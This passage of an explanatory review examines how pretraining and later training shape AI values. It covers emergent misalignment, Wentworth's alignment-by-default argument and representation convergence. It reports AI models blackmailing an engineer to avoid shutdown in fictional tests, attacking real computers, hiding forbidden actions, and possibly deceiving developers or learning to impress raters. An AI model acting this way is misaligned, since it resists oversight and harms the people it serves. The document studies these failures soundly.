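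### Misbehaviour that spreads

Developers can also undo good behaviour by accident. If they fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, the model may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The examples don't cover most of these questions, so the new answers must come partly from somewhere else, and pretraining is an obvious candidate.

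Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this in an artificial language, where they could control everything the model learned. Each task had two possible answers, which they called aligned and misaligned, although neither was harmful. They pretrained a small model on a mixture, trained it to give aligned answers everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give misaligned answers to one task on one topic.

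The misaligned answers spread further when the model had learned the task well. For a hard task, they also spread further when pretraining had contained more misaligned answers. Pretraining can therefore affect how far a later change spreads, even after training that makes the model behave well everywhere. It is less certain whether this holds for real harm, because the artificial answers had no meaning that could make one worse than another.

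Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for lasting effects of pretraining in language models with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on narrow sets of examples, including risky financial advice, and scored their answers to hundreds of other questions for harmlessness. They compared these scores with the pretrained model's scores on the same questions. The correlation averaged about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores between questions.

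The models' internal representations of the questions before the narrow fine-tuning were more informative, predicting 20% to 50% of the variation. But the fine-tuning data also mattered, since different datasets led the same model to fail on different questions. One comparison used chemistry answers from a public website where users vote on them. Fine-tuning on the lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated answers caused some.

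Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI didn't protect against this kind of damage, which suggests that pretraining doesn't firmly fix a model's dispositions. The damage is also easy to repair. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers, the rate of misaligned answers fell close to zero in most cases, even when the good answers came from a different task. The pretrained model seems to make some kinds of spread easier, but later training can still do a great deal to worsen or improve its behavior.

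### What later training can change

A small amount of post-training can greatly change how a model answers. In blind comparisons by Sencar and colleagues, specialists preferred the model fine-tuned on experts' example answers in 51.3% of judgments and the model trained without them in 14.4%, and the rest were ties. But the questions resembled those in the training data. A harder test is how a model acts in situations its post-training did not cover.

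In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in these tests they were using tools and acting on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters. As evidence, they point out that the models misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

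The researchers tried to fix this by training the model on about 10,000 examples of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but this lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they replaced these examples with answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data of this kind lowered it to about 1%. However, this training did not improve the model's behaviour in a separate, broader set of automated tests, so a developer who relied on the original test would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was not.

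A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. The model has no tools and faces no threat. This data matched the best result on the original test using about 1/28 as much text, and also improved behaviour in the broader tests. The quality of the reasoning was crucial, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

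Researchers trained base models on documents about an AI constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, all written in the style of pretraining data. A large enough collection cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic reports in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that training a model on a description of its intended behaviour also improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

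These experiments make it harder to separate pretraining from later training. The stories came late, but they changed the model's predictions about AI characters in much the same way as Tice and colleagues' documents did. The results support the view that pretraining supplies a model's defaults, which show up where post-training has left gaps, and that developers can change those defaults afterwards. The results also make it harder to attribute a model's values to pretraining alone, because people wrote the constitution that specified what the new text should teach.

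The change seems incomplete. Even after this training, a model answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about its own. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and warn that their tests can't rule out serious misbehaviour in other situations.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less encouraging about the same company's work, reporting that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that successes like those in *Teaching Claude Why* are still hard to repeat, though it doesn't contradict them, since the most direct training failed to carry over there too. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real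 people's computers and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, so the failures are no longer confined to fictional tests.

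## The argument that predictive training learns human values

Developers would have much less to correct after pretraining if a model that learned to predict people also learned what they value. John Wentworth, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), argues that this could happen without any special effort. Wentworth, an independent researcher, is asking about *alignment*, which here means that an AI pursues what people actually value. The argument has five steps:

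1. A model that predicts the world well enough must contain human values somewhere, because values affect what people do.
2. Containing them is not enough, because someone also has to be able to point to them inside the model.
3. Models trained for prediction form simple internal concepts of things that matter at a distance, such as trees.
4. Human values are one of these things, so models will form a simple concept of them too.
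5. When developers later train the model on imperfect feedback, it will use this concept instead of learning how people produce the feedback.

Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that models trained for prediction would end up with a simple concept of human values. If they did, he gave the last step a 10% to 20% chance of working. Together these imply a 7% to 14% chance for the whole path, and his own figure was about 10%. He thought the chance of lasting success was perhaps half that, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to check that it was aligned itself. These are personal estimates, but they show that he considered the last step by far the least likely to work.

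### Values inside a simulation

A thought experiment explains the first two steps. A computer simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they do, including which charities they support and which promises they break, so it would have to contain their values in the same way that their bodies do. But an engineer who wanted an AI to act on those values would have only a vast list of molecules, with nothing to indicate which patterns make up a value. Similarly, a simulation of a forest would contain every tree without containing a list of trees. Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone can't define human values, and that the hard part is identifying them within the model.

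One objection to the first step is that real models predict text or images instead of molecules, and some values leave little trace in what people do. In *The Pointers Problem*, a companion essay, Wentworth gives the example of caring about the happiness of strangers one will never affect. A person's choices cannot reveal how much they care, because none of those choices makes any difference to the strangers. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the term "underdetermination problem" for the general difficulty that many different sets of values fit the same behaviour.

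A defender can reply that people also write about distant strangers, and a language model has to predict that writing. This reply helps the argument, but the model then learns what people write about their values, which may differ from the values themselves. The argument's first step is also only certain for a nearly perfect predictor. Current models fall well short of that, and in the tests on Psych-201, even giving base models a participant's age and background hardly improved their predictions.

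A different objection to the second step is that an engineer could ask the people in the simulation what they value. Even if the engineer could find them among the molecules, their answers would depend on what they had noticed. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. The person gives a low rank only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. An AI that learned from these rankings might conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news, when in fact they want the victims to be safe, whether or not they ever hear about them.

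People can also value things that don't exist. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy wants real ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. An accurate picture of the world contains nothing that matches "ghost", but an AI that adopts the person's picture will make worse predictions. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, if anything, each part of a person's mental picture corresponds to. Wentworth regarded it as the main conceptual barrier to alignment, but thought it had a solution for at least some concepts, such as "tree", because even an alien could notice that trees resemble one another and that examining one tells you something about the rest.

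### Trees and other natural abstractions

The exact position of each cell in a tree makes no practical difference to someone a kilometre away, because air movement in between drowns out its effects. A few facts do matter at that distance, for example that the tree is an oak and will lose its leaves in autumn. Wentworth calls a concept a *natural abstraction* if it summarises all the information about something that is relevant far away, and if the summary hardly depends on what counts as far. He later built a research plan around this idea, which he explains in the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022).

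A real network has too little capacity to simulate the world molecule by molecule, so it has to summarise, and the most useful summaries should be much the same for any network. As evidence, Wentworth points out that many networks have a single unit, or one direction in their representations, that responds to trees, although nobody designed it to.

One objection is that the best summary depends on what a model has to predict and from what data. People who have never seen snow have no use for a concept of it, and image networks have learned to rely on watermarks and colour fringes from camera lenses, which people ignore. Wentworth answers that people who move somewhere snowy soon recognise snow as a kind of thing, so the concept comes from the world and people need only the right data to learn it. If so, networks trained on very different data about the same world should represent it in similar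 ways, which researchers can test.

### Whether networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, and in this analogy a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

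Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models and found that those that could do more tasks represented images more similarly. They then compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched, so two matches would score 0.2. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, and they leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or poor agreement.

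They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence, which builds on van den Oord and colleagues' result about contrastive training. If things that occur close together count as matches, a contrastive network will learn, under certain conditions and apart from a constant,

similarity of a and b = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If a dog and a beach each appear in 10% of scenes and both appear in 2%, the similarity is ln (0.02/0.01) ≈ 0.69. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes and the similarity would be 0. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Captions then occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures do, so a model of either kind learns the same similarities.

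Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. One caption can fit thousands of photographs, and Huh and colleagues accept that no image clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". This seriously limits an argument about values, since many things people value are equally hard to photograph.

Several groups challenged the experimental evidence in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. They represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and models with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions among the pictures, measured how high the scores still went, and counted only what exceeded that level. One common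 measure compares all the similarities in two models at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

Even the agreement between image and language models about which items are neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other car. Among millions, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched 15 million items and found that the agreement score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two image models, or two language models, still scored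 between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between images and text held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items, so the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this, because lengthening them stopped helping after about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on knowledge and reasoning tests no longer went with a closer match to the image model.

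Researchers still disagree about whether anything beyond neighbourhoods converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of connections, then counted the connections that two models shared. More capable models shared more of them, which suggests agreement on a larger scale, though the distances between items still differed. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared connections join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also found that correcting for chance can remove a real trend, depending on how researchers choose which layers to compare. They consider global convergence an open question.

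The results also depend on which pictures are used. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, found that image and language models agreed up to twice as much on pictures that different image models represented similarly as on pictures they represented differently.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that all this evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without converging on reality. The weaker claim is enough to support the argument for simple concepts such as trees. The evidence for broad categories holds up against all these criticisms, and the dimensions that recur across 162 image models predict people's choices better than the other dimensions do. Values often depend on finer distinctions, such as whether a smile is happy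 or forced, and image and language models agree least on these. None of these experiments tested values directly, so they support the step about simple concepts much better than the step about values.

### Whether values are like trees

Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", because knowing about one person helps to predict others. He expects values to be part of the short summary that describes humans, much as the way branches grow is part of the summary of a tree. Such a summary may seem unlikely to capture human values, since evolution gave people a jumble of drives that happened to help their ancestors survive. Wentworth replies that a tree is also a messy product of evolution, yet "tree" is still a useful concept.

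The comparison is weaker where cultures disagree. People everywhere can recognise a tree, but they differ on how much obedience children owe their parents. Wentworth has said this is the main kind of argument that makes him doubt that values are a natural abstraction. He later explained that he was confident mainly about the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, rather than quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He said his 70% estimate had covered this claim and the general idea of natural abstractions together, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain about values themselves.

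This is a significantly weaker claim, because the 70% in the original essay was for a simple concept of human values. A model could have excellent concepts of freedom and safety but no simple concept of how much freedom people would give up to be safer. One possible reply is that people need shared concepts even to disagree, so a model that has them has already learned much of what it needs. Developers would then need much less feedback, since it would only have to teach the model how people weigh things it already recognises. They would still need some, though, and would have to decide whose weighing to teach.

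### The narrow window for feedback

Feedback from people is only a rough guide to what they value. Raters overlook mistakes and reward confident writing, so a model that learned exactly what they approve of would learn to impress them. Wentworth suggests that sufficiently noisy feedback might prevent this, because the model may never learn how raters reach their verdicts and may instead use its existing concept of human values, which fits the verdicts fairly well.

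Bayes' rule shows how this could work. One hypothesis is that feedback on polished but wrong answers follows people's real values, and the other is that it follows whatever impresses raters. Suppose the model's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of real values, because it already has a simple concept of them and would have to learn the raters' habits from scratch.

- With fairly consistent raters, the first hypothesis might predict approval of such an answer 10% of the time and the second 90%. Each approval then multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 9. Four approvals in a row multiply them by 6,561, which wipes out the head start.
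- With erratic raters, the two predictions might be 40% and 60%, so an approval multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and a rejection divides them by 1.5. If six in ten answers win approval, it takes about 85 answers to wipe out the head start.
- With completely random verdicts, the model learns nothing about the raters, but nothing about what people want either.

The feedback therefore has to be good enough to guide the model towards human values, but too poor to reveal how raters really decide. Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and expects most of the objectives developers use to fail at least one.

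A strong objection is that the head start may not exist either. A model that predicts people well will also have concepts of what people say about their values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. If feedback consists of what people say, these concepts will fit it better than real values do, and the model will already have learned them. In the example, the odds would start near 1 to 1, and the first few approvals would be enough to decide between the two. Wentworth accepted this objection and said it was exactly why he expected the path to fail even if natural abstractions exist.

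One proposed remedy is to suppress the model's concepts of what people say while it learns from feedback, but even the person who proposed it doubted that it would work. Another is to make the desired concept more prominent before that learning begins, as alignment pretraining does with stories about well-behaved AI. The danger already exists in current models. Canavan and colleagues found that methods meant to identify factually correct statements picked out the statements' political leaning instead.

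Developers can also train many models and keep those that seem to behave well. Wentworth thinks this makes success more plausible, but selecting among models repeats the problem because it favours those that look good to developers. A model could pass by deceiving them, even unintentionally, and the process would not reveal it.

### Knowing values and acting on them

GPT-4, released in 2023, usually gave sensible answers to questions about right and wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger more hopeful. All three were well-known pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

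Barnett distinguishes three things: an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about good outcomes. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't guarantee that people have such a function. Without claiming that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, Barnett argues that it came close to providing the function, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person and say so openly.

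The dispute is partly about whether MIRI's researchers had expected such a function to be hard to build. Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used an example from the cartoon *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that the instruction had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also cites Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. The wish could come true in ways that kill her, because it doesn't mention her life or health.

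Yudkowsky has since added a note to the essay rejecting this reading. He writes that the essay was about how complicated human values are, and so how much an AI's goals would have to include for it to want the right thing. It was never about whether an AI could understand or predict those values, which he thought a superintelligent one obviously could. Soares likewise said he had long thought most of the problem was directing a powerful AI at any chosen goal.

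A year later, Barnett restated the argument in terms of behaviour. Language models usually do what the user meant, whereas people had feared that an AI would pursue a badly worded goal with absurd literalness. This version is stronger because it concerns what models do as well as what they know. It is still weak evidence for Wentworth's argument, because developers had trained GPT-4 on human feedback after pretraining. It also doesn't show whether the model follows people's values or a concept of what they approve of, since both would lead to the same responses in most ordinary conversations.

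Some critics answer that ordinary conversations are too easy a test. If a model wrongly approves one in every thousand harmful plans, someone who asks about ten has only a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. But a powerful system that searches a million harmful plans for any the model approves would find about a thousand. A model can therefore match human judgment in conversation and still be unsafe as a target for a system that searches hard for high scores.

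The two sides also mean different things by "human values." Barnett roughly means the judgments ordinary people give when asked. Some critics mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which is closer to what people would endorse than to a prediction of what they would say. A model could do very well by Barnett's standard and still repeat moral mistakes that most people make.

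Knowing what people value may make a model more likely to act on it. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that today's models understand words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes.

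The Claude models that used blackmail in fictional tests could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong, so that knowledge didn't stop them. But training them to give ethical advice also improved how they acted, which is roughly what we would expect if Carlsmith's argument is right.
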